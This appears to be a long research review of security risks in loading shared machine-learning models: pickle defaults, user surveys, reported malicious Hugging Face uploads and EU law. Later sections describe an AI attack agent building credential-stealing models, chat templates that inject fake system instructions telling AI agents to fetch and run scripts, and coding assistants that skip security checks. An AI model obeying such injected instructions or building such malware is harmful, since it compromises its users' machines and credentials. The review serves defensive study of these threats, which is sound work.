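|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Refuse pickled objects when loading | Old and new | `allow_pickle=True` |
| Transformers | Save models as safetensors | New only | Choose the older format when saving |
| PyTorch | Restrict what a pickle can import when loading | Old and new | `weights_only=False` |

A safer default for loading protects users immediately, even from files made years earlier, but some of those files will no longer load. A safer default for saving breaks much less because existing models stay as they are. It doesn't protect against attackers, who can still save malicious models in the old format. It helps indirectly, because once most legitimate models are available as safetensors, users and hubs can refuse pickle without losing much.

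The low share of pickle in new repositories is consistent with the change in transformers having worked. Casey and colleagues' data fit too, since most of the safetensors files that people added without the conversion tool came after November 2023. But there were only about 18 of these files, all in repositories older than the format. That is too few to tell whether the new default caused the shift to safetensors or the format was becoming popular anyway.

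A library can undo a safer default in another library that it uses. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras still passed `allow_pickle=True` when loading weights from one kind of NumPy file, long after NumPy had changed its default. A report submitted to the bug bounty service huntr in February 2024 appears to have been rejected. Keras fixed the problem in January 2025 without issuing an advisory or a CVE record. The file type was rarely used, so the danger was probably small, but Keras users had lacked NumPy's protection and had no obvious way to find out.

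PyTorch may eventually change how it saves models as well. In April 2026, safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the risk of pickle files was acceptable when machine learning was young but would not stay acceptable as sharing models became central to the field. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model*, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call the move a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". Neither announcement sets a date for that goal.

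### What download counts can show

Download counts help identify which models and formats are in demand, and so where a protection could matter most, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people are at risk. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From the Best* that Hugging Face's monthly figure includes automated downloads. They ranked 66,909 models by downloads and by likes, which users give by hand, and found a correlation of 0.36 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A model with millions of downloads may therefore have fewer enthusiastic users than its download count suggests.

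Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. A test server that fetches a model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads without a person being involved, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 employees adds only one.

Whether a pickle file can run an attacker's code depends on which file the program opens, which version of PyTorch it uses and whether anyone has turned the protection off. Even a perfect download count would not include this information, and none of the studies recorded it for actual users.

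This makes it hard to judge PyTorch's new default by what people download. Someone with version 2.6 can download the same pickle file as before and load it much more safely, so the default could have protected many people without changing the download counts. The rise in pickle downloads up to March 2025 therefore doesn't show that the default failed. Kellas and colleagues also took their last measurement only about two months after version 2.6 came out. The 9.3% in *DITTO* isn't evidence that the default succeeded, because Transformers had started saving models as safetensors more than a year earlier and GGUF had become a common choice for language models.

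The effect on a single program is much clearer, because any call to `torch.load` that keeps the default setting now uses the allowlist. To estimate how many people this protects, researchers would need to know how many programs keep the default and how many computers run a recent version. PyPI's public statistics could help estimate the second number, as they did for Keras.

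## What users believe about safe settings and scanned models

Most frameworks and hubs leave users to decide whether to load a model, but download counts don't show how they decide. Digregorio and colleagues used a survey to measure how much setting names and the presence of scanners affect people's confidence.

### The Milan survey

The researchers recruited people through social media and by contacting machine learning professionals in universities and companies. They didn't say the survey was about security, because they wanted to know which concerns people would raise unprompted. The survey was anonymous and had 14 multiple-choice questions, six of which also let people answer in their own words.

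Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields such as data science and robotics. On average, they rated their expertise in machine learning at 3.47 on a scale from 1 (basic familiarity) to 5 (expert).

Participants saw four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed in whether weights-only loading was on. For the script with weights-only loading on, the researchers added that the code defining the model had to come separately, possibly from something someone else had shared.

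Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They also gave reasons for any discomfort, either in their own words or from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and security risks.

| Script | Mean comfort (out of 10) | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
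| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

The Keras ratings varied widely with safe mode off, but most were high with it on. The PyTorch ratings varied widely in both cases, which the researchers take as a sign of uncertainty.

Eight people still worried about code execution with safe mode on, including four of the nine cybersecurity specialists. The other five specialists and 40 of the 44 non-specialists didn't report this worry.

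Thirty-nine of the 53 participants (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

### How consistent the changes were

The researchers compared each person's two ratings for the same framework using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the increases with the decreases. If the setting made no difference, a result as lopsided as the one for Keras would occur by chance about three times in a billion, and one as lopsided as the one for PyTorch about once in 185 times.

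The effect size was 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch. Zero would mean that increases and decreases in comfort balanced out, and a higher number means that ratings changed more consistently in one direction. Almost everyone whose Keras rating changed must therefore have felt more comfortable with safe mode on. Most people also preferred PyTorch's protected setting, but a noticeable minority felt less comfortable with it.

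Digregorio and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is that people may see having to get the model's code elsewhere as a risk, which would be reasonable. The other is that the name "safe mode" implies safety, while "weights only" describes what the file should contain.

The results with the protections off also suggest that a setting's name affects how comfortable people feel using it. Both unprotected scripts let a malicious file run any code, yet people were 1.4 points more comfortable with the PyTorch one, and 25 of the 53 didn't mention code execution as a worry. Someone who reads `safe_mode=False` can guess that it is dangerous without knowing Keras, while `weights_only=False` could easily look like a request for a more complete file. However, the frameworks differ in other ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the name. To do that, researchers could show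 people the same loading function with different names for the setting.

### Whether the added comfort was a mistake

Digregorio and colleagues call users' trust in safe mode "misplaced" and a serious security issue in itself. They found several ways for a malicious file to run code even with safe mode on.

But people should feel more comfortable when a protection is on, because both settings stop the simplest attacks. Malicious files also seem to be rare on Hugging Face, so someone who knows about the flaws in safe mode could still reasonably give it 8 out of 10.

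The survey doesn't establish how comfortable people should have been with each setting, so it can't show whether an increase of 3.3 points was too much. The researchers could have asked which attacks each setting would stop and compared the answers with the attacks it actually stops. The answers about code execution come closer to this but are ambiguous, because someone who didn't select that worry may have thought an attack was impossible or just unlikely. These answers also aren't independent of the comfort ratings, because participants gave them to explain their discomfort.

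The sample is also small and self-selected. Even if the 53 participants had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share who worry about code execution with safe mode on could plausibly be from 8% to 27%. But they came through social media and direct contact with a group of security researchers, and the researchers call the findings indicative, not representative. Cybersecurity specialists made up 17% of the participants, probably a larger share than among people who load models generally, so the survey may overstate how much typical users worry.

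The survey also differs from how people normally load models. Someone who sees two scripts that are identical except for one setting will pay attention to that setting, but real code often doesn't include it because both protections are now defaults. The survey therefore shows how people react to a visible label and gives little evidence about those who never see one.

The question about hubs is harder to interpret. People might feel more comfortable with Hugging Face because of its scanners, because it is well known, or because their colleagues use it. The researchers conclude that scanning has a significant effect on perception, but their question doesn't separate scanning from the other reasons.

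### What developers say about safetensors

Developers' discussions offer another view of what they care about, because nobody asked them to rate anything. Casey and colleagues searched Stack Overflow, GitHub and the discussion board of Hugging Face's conversion tool for mentions of safetensors. They selected the posts and proposed code changes that best matched their search terms and removed irrelevant ones, which left 418 items. Two researchers then labelled each item by topic. Their agreement score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

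Some developers mentioned pickle's security risk when comparing it with safetensors, and one predicted that the industry would switch to safetensors because of it. But many discussions were about practical matters, such as how to load or convert a file or fix an error. In one proposed change, a developer discussed turning off safe saving because a model didn't support it.

Developers in one Hugging Face repository discussed automating the comparison between a converted model and the original, to make sure that conversion hadn't changed the model's results. They confirmed that the tool checked inference (running the model) but not the model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes. An owner who cares about security may therefore still have a good reason to hesitate before accepting a converted file.

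Casey and colleagues conclude that developers are increasingly motivated to adopt secure formats, but the discussions support this only weakly. People who post about safetensors are already interested in it or having trouble with it, and the researchers chose the closest matches instead of a random sample. Most of the conversions they studied also came from Hugging Face's tool, and accepting a ready-made file takes much less motivation than making one.

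### What developers think the remote-code flag does

Siddiq and colleagues used a similar method to study the remote-code flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. They kept 612 items, most of them GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Two researchers judged which items were relevant, and a more experienced researcher settled their disagreements. The two had an agreement score of only 0.50, so a different pair might have chosen a noticeably different set.

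Some developers understood the danger and refused to use the flag, or copied a model's repository and edited the code to avoid needing it. Others thought the flag only allowed the library to load metadata (descriptive information about the model) and didn't know they were giving permission to run a stranger's code.

Another group confused the flag with fixing a model's version. Some believed that choosing a version automatically turned on the flag, or that turning on the flag fixed the version. Someone with the second belief could turn on the flag and think they had also followed Hugging Face's advice to fix the version. Even among developers who worried about security, many didn't know which files would run or whether anyone had checked them.

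The study also suggests who developers think should do the work. Many wanted maintainers and platforms to "just make it work". Some asked for a model's custom code to be added to the official library, which would remove the need for the flag and make the library's maintainers, rather than each user, responsible for reviewing the code. However, most of the developers may have been asking for convenience rather than protection.

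### Whom practitioners expect to check

Interviews about related risks suggest that organisations often expect their suppliers to have dealt with security. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Many security analysts assumed that Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against attempts to manipulate models. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, thought this might be because analysts expect large companies such as Google and Facebook to test their libraries thoroughly. Organisations also pushed responsibility onto the companies that sold them machine learning as a service.

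These interviews are old and mostly concerned attacks such as corrupting training data or fooling a model with crafted inputs. Still, they show that organisations paid little attention to suppliers' files at the time. When asked which attack would affect them most, none of the organisations chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies.

People who build the components may not accept the responsibility users assign to them. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus found in interviews published in 2023 that engineers took responsibility only for the parts of a system they directly controlled. If users assume that a framework's makers have dealt with malicious models, and the makers consider only their own code, neither will check the model.

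Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who reused models from Hugging Face. Most used popularity to choose between models, partly because they took it as a sign that the community trusted a model. Only three raised security or privacy risks as a challenge, while ten mentioned missing information and nine said models didn't perform as claimed.

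Popularity is a reasonable clue when there is little else to go on. Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face (3.19%) had verified their identity. Cryptographic signing, which Hugging Face tells users to look for, was even rarer, at 0.21%. These figures are several years old and may have risen since.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where ten practitioners from eight companies said it was hard to choose outside models they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements with suppliers and on internal checks. A small firm that downloads a model from a stranger has no such agreement and may have nobody to do the checks. The practitioners were also interested in having large platforms such as Google or GitHub publish vetted collections of open-source libraries, so that smaller teams wouldn't have to assess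 each one themselves. That idea was about ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies to models.

### What developers' code shows

How comfortable people say they are with a model may not match how carefully they check it or whether they load it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at what developers do. Of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged as security risks, they found 3,757 named in public code on GitHub.

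They then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files, and looked for recurring patterns in how the code handled these models. None of the patterns included checking where a model came from or whether someone had altered it. When the code did check something before loading, it was usually a practical matter, such as whether the computer already had a copy. In 48 cases, the developer had explicitly turned on the remote-code flag.

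This is better evidence of behaviour than the Milan survey, but it doesn't prove that the developers were careless. A developer could have read the warning, inspected the model and decided it was harmless without any of this appearing in the code. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious either. Nguyen and colleagues also counted code as lacking a protection if it didn't mention the setting, even where the setting is on by default.

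### The user as the last check

Users who judge a protection mainly by what its maker calls it are poorly placed to catch what it misses. Someone who sees the words "safe mode" may worry less about a file that gets past it, and a "Safe" label on Hugging Face may have the same effect even when no scanner could read the file. The maker can still state in its policy that the user made the final decision, but the wording it chose for the protection influenced that decision.

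It would be unfair to blame users for this. Most can't test a loader themselves, so it is sensible for them to rely on its name and documentation, and a policy that expects them to distrust both requires knowledge they don't have. Digregorio and colleagues recommend that makers describe protections in terms that match what the protections guarantee. For example, a name such as "block embedded code" would describe what Keras's safe mode was designed to do without implying that it stops every attack. Better names would make users' judgements more accurate but wouldn't help them find an attack that the protection misses.

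Some users also let an AI coding assistant choose their software. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether assistants use the security information published with software packages, such as signatures and lists of components. The assistants opened this information in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified it in none. The tests covered packages, not models, but a user who assumes that the assistant has checked a download could be making the same mistake as one who assumes that the framework has. The paper recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant, so that it happens before every installation.

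## Reported attacks: who noticed, who acted and who paid

Few users can recognise a malicious model. In the attacks reported since 2024, the person who found the model was nearly always a security researcher with no connection to the uploader or the victim. Hugging Face then removed the model, often within a day. The researchers could rarely tell who had already loaded it or what harm they had suffered.

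### JFrog's hundred models

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counts only models with "real, harmful payloads". A payload is the part of a file that does what the attacker wants. But JFrog says that most of the payloads it saw came from researchers or bug hunters trying to show that they could run code. One just opened the calculator on a Mac. The number of real attacks was therefore probably much lower than 100.

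About a fifth of the models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. PyTorch models made up 95% of the total.

JFrog looked most closely at goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Loading it would open a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. After someone deleted the model, JFrog found the same code in a model by a user called star23, with a warning on the model's page not to download it. JFrog objected that researchers shouldn't publish working attacks that connect to real addresses. That seems right, since the file does the same thing on a stranger's computer whatever the uploader's motives.

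JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake passwords and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command. The uploader may have been running a test or may have noticed the trap.

Users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it after several complaints. JFrog infers from the complaints that these users were victims, although they could have spotted the code without running it. This is the only case here that ordinary users seem to have reported.

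JFrog's researchers had also uploaded a model that got past Hugging Face's scanner and carried no warning, so a security company's count of suspicious models on the hub can include models that its own researchers uploaded.

### When Hugging Face loads the model

In April 2024, the cloud security company Wiz showed that an uploaded model could also be used to attack Hugging Face. Visitors to the hub can try out a model on its website, and Hugging Face loads the model on its own servers to run it. It did so even with pickle files that its scanner had marked as dangerous.

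Wiz's researchers copied GPT-2, an older language model, and changed it to open a reverse shell during loading. They uploaded it as a private model and asked the website for a prediction, which gave them control of a program on one of Hugging Face's servers. The attack then continued in three steps:

1. The server belonged to a cluster of machines in Amazon's cloud. The researchers asked an internal Amazon service for the machine's identity, which the service gave them.
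2. They used that identity to obtain a token, a kind of temporary password, that the cluster accepted as coming from one of its own machines.
3. With the token, they read stored passwords and keys that could have opened the way to other customers' private models.

Wiz says the first step exploited a common misconfiguration or insecure default in Amazon's service. Hugging Face had apparently kept Amazon's default, just as many users of machine learning frameworks keep the frameworks' defaults.

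The researchers also attacked Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications, and this attack did not require a model. Code that ran while Hugging Face was building an application could overwrite any of the finished applications in a store that many customers shared.

Neither Wiz nor Hugging Face reported any harm to customers. Hugging Face became a Wiz customer, which gives both companies a reason to present the episode as a success.

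Researchers at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, attacked another service that loads strangers' models. They built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot that converts models to safetensors, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. An attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's repositories under the bot's name. The real bot makes so many proposals that a fake proposal might have looked routine.

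Hugging Face was in a better position to deal with the weaknesses than most people who load models, because researchers told it about them privately, it had engineers to fix them, and each fix protected all its customers.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

A ByteDance intern put malicious code into checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Training a large model can take weeks, so engineers save checkpoints regularly and can resume from them. A colleague only had to load one of these files, a normal part of the job, to run the code. PyTorch's developers cited this sabotage when they changed their default.

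ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024 and publicly confirmed the sabotage that October. It said the intern had disrupted a research project without affecting its commercial products, and it rejected press reports of more than $10 million in damage. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

The ByteDance case is the only one here in which a named victim put a figure on its loss, though a claim in a lawsuit isn't a neutral estimate. ByteDance also knew whom to sue, which a firm that loads a model from an anonymous account usually doesn't. Hugging Face's terms exclude most of what such a firm might try to recover from the hub.

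### Files that scanners could not read

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells but had no "unsafe" label. The uploader had compressed them in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP, so PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them and a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a new method than a serious attempt to trick anyone.

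The pickle data inside was also broken, but only after the malicious instructions, so Python would run the attack and then stop with an error. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, checked that the file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. ReversingLabs demonstrated the problem by adding one byte near the end of a working pickle file. Picklescan then reported an error but didn't flag the dangerous function, which Python still ran.

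ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

A similar trick worked in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository labelled as a model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. It held a 10-kilobyte pickle file, about 30,000 times smaller than the real weights. The uploader had packed it in an old PyTorch format based on TAR archives, which scanners designed for ZIP files couldn't read. Every scanner on the hub either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. People downloaded the model 108 times in three days, and Hugging Face removed it after the finder reported it.

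Loading the file could give an attacker control of the computer, but probably not if the user had a recent version of PyTorch with its default settings. An unknown number of the 108 downloads would therefore have been harmless. Hugging Face could have caught the file without a better malware scanner by comparing the file's size with that of the model it was supposed to contain.

A malicious model may remain available even after a scanner detects it. In May 2026, the researcher Hala Ali reported a model whose pickle files searched the victim's computer, read sensitive files and connected to an outside server. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it (Ali, 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report*).

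### Repositories that ask users to run code

Some attackers got users to run malicious code themselves instead of hiding it in the weights. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The uploader had copied the real model's description almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script failed silently on other systems, but on Windows it fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

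The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. Many practitioners use popularity to decide which models to trust, so the attacker had good reason to fake it. The hub's ranking then showed the repository to even more people.

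Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer recommended that anyone who had run the script on Windows wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. This work could easily take a small firm several days, even if the attacker never used what they stole.

Later in 2026, attackers used fake Qwen2 test models to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. Pluto Security found 31 such repositories under seven accounts, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, an article on a Russian security news site. The attackers targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on servers with graphics cards. The victim had to turn on the remote-code flag, which allows a repository's code to run. The malware then started before any model had loaded.

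The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the Linux operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so an administrator who deleted the miner could still have an intruder on the server.

Hugging Face's outside scanners missed the attack because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the attack used harmful but otherwise ordinary Python code. Pluto discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker accidentally left in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote about the campaign on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available from another account.

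The repositories had over 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them of qwen2-tiny. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The victims probably lost more, because they paid for the computing time and had to clean up their servers. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a malicious model from a hub reached a real victim.

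Hostile models don't normally get CVE records, so security teams that rely on those records would have had to hear about the attack some other way.

### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a set of credential-stealing models that an AI agent appeared to have built, uploaded and tested. The agent, ARTEX, is an attack tool that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

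The agent's first model imitated a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, and could attack in three ways:

- Python files in the repository would run if the user turned on the remote-code flag.
- Two pickle files contained the same malicious code. PyTorch's default setting blocks files like these.
- The chat template tried to run commands on the computer. The transformers library blocks this by processing templates in a restricted environment, but some programs that serve models don't.

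The code collected passwords and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after publication, it ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights. It had no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. The only stolen data JFrog found was the operator's own, so no other loss is known. Two of the three attacks would have failed against someone using current versions of PyTorch and transformers with the default settings. The other required the user to agree to run a stranger's code.

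### The Malspark scan

Most of these reports begin with a suspicious model, so they can't show how common such models are. On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a project by a researcher who publishes under the name Düzgün, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious ones, all containing GGUF files, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

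Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program hidden after the end of the model's weights, in a part of the file that programs such as llama.cpp don't read. The model worked normally, and loading it did nothing harmful. The attacker then changed the chat template so that the model would start every answer with a line of commands for PowerShell, a Windows tool. If the user ran that line, it extracted and started the hidden program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

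Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and added the commands on 26 November, so anyone who inspected the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. Most of the downloads may have come before the change. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that those copies contain the hidden program but not the instruction that starts it.

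The other three repositories, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the user had given the agent permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

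Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. Its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, a check that Hugging Face added after the 2023 audit. Developers of GGUF loaders could probably add a similar check. But models in the safetensors format also come with chat templates, so the attack on agents could work with them too.

### How rare malicious models are

Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. This understates the share of malicious models on the hub, because Düzgün searched for only two tricks, one of which works only in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Measured against those, the rate is about one in 45,000.

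Digregorio and colleagues found a rate about 13 times higher than that among Keras and PyTorch files. Those formats make an attack easier, and the researchers didn't limit their search to known tricks. Also, one study counted files and the other counted repositories. Both still suggest that a user who picks a model at random is very unlikely to get a malicious one. The risk is higher for people who follow a trending list or a search result that an attacker has influenced.

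### The copy on Ollama

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. By the next day, Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, and Faisal put total downloads at 2,807. Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that all five were disabled. They had been online for about a week at most.

One of timdedid's models was also on Ollama, a separate service for distributing and running language models. Cornelißen found it still available there on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face. Removing a model from one hub leaves copies elsewhere and on people's computers in place. Hubs could share the hashes of files they remove, which would have been enough to find this copy.

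### How the cases compare

The table includes the main incidents. "Unknown" means that no figure has been published.

| Incident | What a victim had to do | Who found it | Downloads | Known losses | What the hub or company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goober2, 2024 | Load the model | JFrog | Unknown | None | Model deleted, unclear by whom |
| Hugging Face's servers, 2024 | Load users' pickle files | Wiz | None needed | None | Fixed the weaknesses |
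| ByteDance, 2024 | Load a colleague's checkpoint | Unknown | None needed | 8 million yuan claimed in court | Dismissed and sued the intern |
| Broken pickle files, 2025 | Unpack and load the model | ReversingLabs | Unknown | None | Removed within 24 hours of the report |
| Fake Qwen2, March 2026 | Load it without PyTorch's protection | Independent researcher | 108 in three days | None | Removed after the report |
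| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Run a script on Windows | HiddenLayer | About 244,000, mostly suspect | Unknown | Removed after the report |
| Fake Qwen2 miners, autumn 2026 | Turn on the remote-code flag | Pluto Security | Over 32,000 | About $5,000 earned by the attacker | Removed, but copies returned |
| ARTEX agent, November 2026 | Turn on the flag or use weaker settings | JFrog | Unknown | The operator's own keys | Disabled the same day |
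| Malspark's five models, November 2026 | Run a command, or let an agent do so | Düzgün | 2,428 by 27 November | Unknown | Disabled within about a day of publication |

Hugging Face's written policy commits it only to scanning and warning, but in practice it usually removes a malicious model once someone reports it. It seems to depend heavily on outsiders for those reports. The people who found these models also did much of the work of warning those who had already downloaded the files, by publishing file names, hashes and cleanup instructions.

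### What the reports leave out

Many of those who found these attacks sell protection against them. JFrog and ReversingLabs, for example, both end their reports by recommending their own products. Such sellers have a reason to choose alarming examples, particularly ones that a competitor's scanner missed. Their technical findings are easier to trust than their estimates of the danger, because other people can check a hash or read the malicious code, as Cornelißen did with the Ollama copy.

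Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Attackers can inflate the count, and many people who download a file never do what the attack requires. Downloading the fake Privacy Filter was harmless unless someone then ran the script on Windows.

The true losses could also be much larger than the known ones. Malware that steals passwords is designed to leave no trace, and a firm whose accounts are broken into months later may never connect the break-in to a model an employee once tried. Firms that do make the connection may prefer not to publicise it. Nearly all the reports concern Hugging Face, the largest hub and the one researchers search most, so attacks through other hubs or through files sent between colleagues are even less likely to become known.

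## What law and official guidance require of each party

A firm that loads a malicious model usually can't identify the attacker, so it may try to recover its losses from the hub or the framework's maintainers. In the European Union, new laws give commercial software makers more duties but mostly exempt people who give software away. The United States has no general statute that holds software makers liable for security flaws. Courts don't seem to have ruled on a case involving a malicious model from a hub, so applying these laws to one is partly guesswork.

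### Manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. It defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. But its duties apply only to those who supply the product as part of a commercial activity.

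A company can give software away and still be acting commercially. The act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation) give examples, such as charging more for support than it costs to provide, or offering a free platform through which the company sells other services. Open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise is outside the act, even if large companies fund it or contribute code.

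It is hard to predict how this applies to Hugging Face's transformers library. The library is free, but Hugging Face sells services on the hub from which the library downloads models. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the act. According to Open Source For You, a news site, the guidance treats a project as commercial if it monetises services through its software or offers a paid enterprise edition. A regulator could argue that transformers brings customers to Hugging Face's paid services, and Hugging Face could reply that the library also works without them. The guidance is not binding, so it wouldn't settle the matter, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that authorities are expected to consult it.

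From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration", unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market. Manufacturers must decide how to meet these requirements through a risk assessment that covers both intended and reasonably foreseeable use.

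Foreseeable use matters because many framework maintainers tell people not to load untrusted models outside a sandbox, and people predictably do it anyway. A commercial manufacturer probably couldn't address that risk with a warning alone. Loading pickle files without restriction by default would be hard to defend, much harder than a default like PyTorch's weights-only loading. However, the act doesn't specify what a secure default is for this kind of software.

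Manufacturers will also have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, once a fix is out, publish a description of the flaw and its severity. In justified cases, they can postpone publication until users have had a chance to update. The public record of CVE-2026-4372 appeared 81 days after Hugging Face fixed the flaw. If transformers counts as a commercial product, Hugging Face would need a good reason for another delay that long.

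### Checking other people's components

A manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product must exercise due diligence so that the component doesn't compromise the product's security. This duty covers free components, including those whose makers have no duties under the act. For example, if a company sold a document-search program built on flair, the text-processing library whose maintainers switched off weights-only loading, the company would be responsible for the security of the whole program, including how flair loads models.

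The recitals suggest checking whether the component carries the EU's conformity mark, gets regular security updates, has vulnerabilities listed in public databases, and passes additional security tests. The first three checks would do little against a malicious model. Malicious models don't normally get CVE records, and a model uploaded last week has no update history. Testing is difficult for the reasons the scanner studies found.

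It is also unclear whether a model counts as a component. The act defines software as computer code that forms part of an electronic information system. A pickle file fits this definition better than a safetensors file. The answer may not matter much to a company that sells a product containing a model, since it has to secure the product either way.

Firms that load models only for internal use are not manufacturers, and the act does not require them to check those models. Any duty to do so must come from other laws, mainly data protection law.

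### Foundations, volunteers and hubs

The act sets lighter rules for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. The PyTorch Foundation seems to fit this definition. A company can also be a steward, so Hugging Face might be one for the transformers library if it isn't the library's manufacturer. Individual volunteers can't be stewards, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations.

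| Duty | Manufacturer | Steward | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes | If involved in development | 11 September 2026; arguable for stewards |
| Ship with secure defaults | Yes | No | 11 December 2027 |
| Check third-party components | Yes | No | 11 December 2027 |
| Fix flaws | Yes, normally for at least five years | Only a policy that encourages developers to do so | 11 December 2027 |
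| Pay fines for breaches | Yes | No | 11 December 2027 |

The duty to provide secure defaults, the most important one for loading models, therefore won't apply to a framework run by a foundation. It also won't apply to any product on the market before 11 December 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies it after that date.

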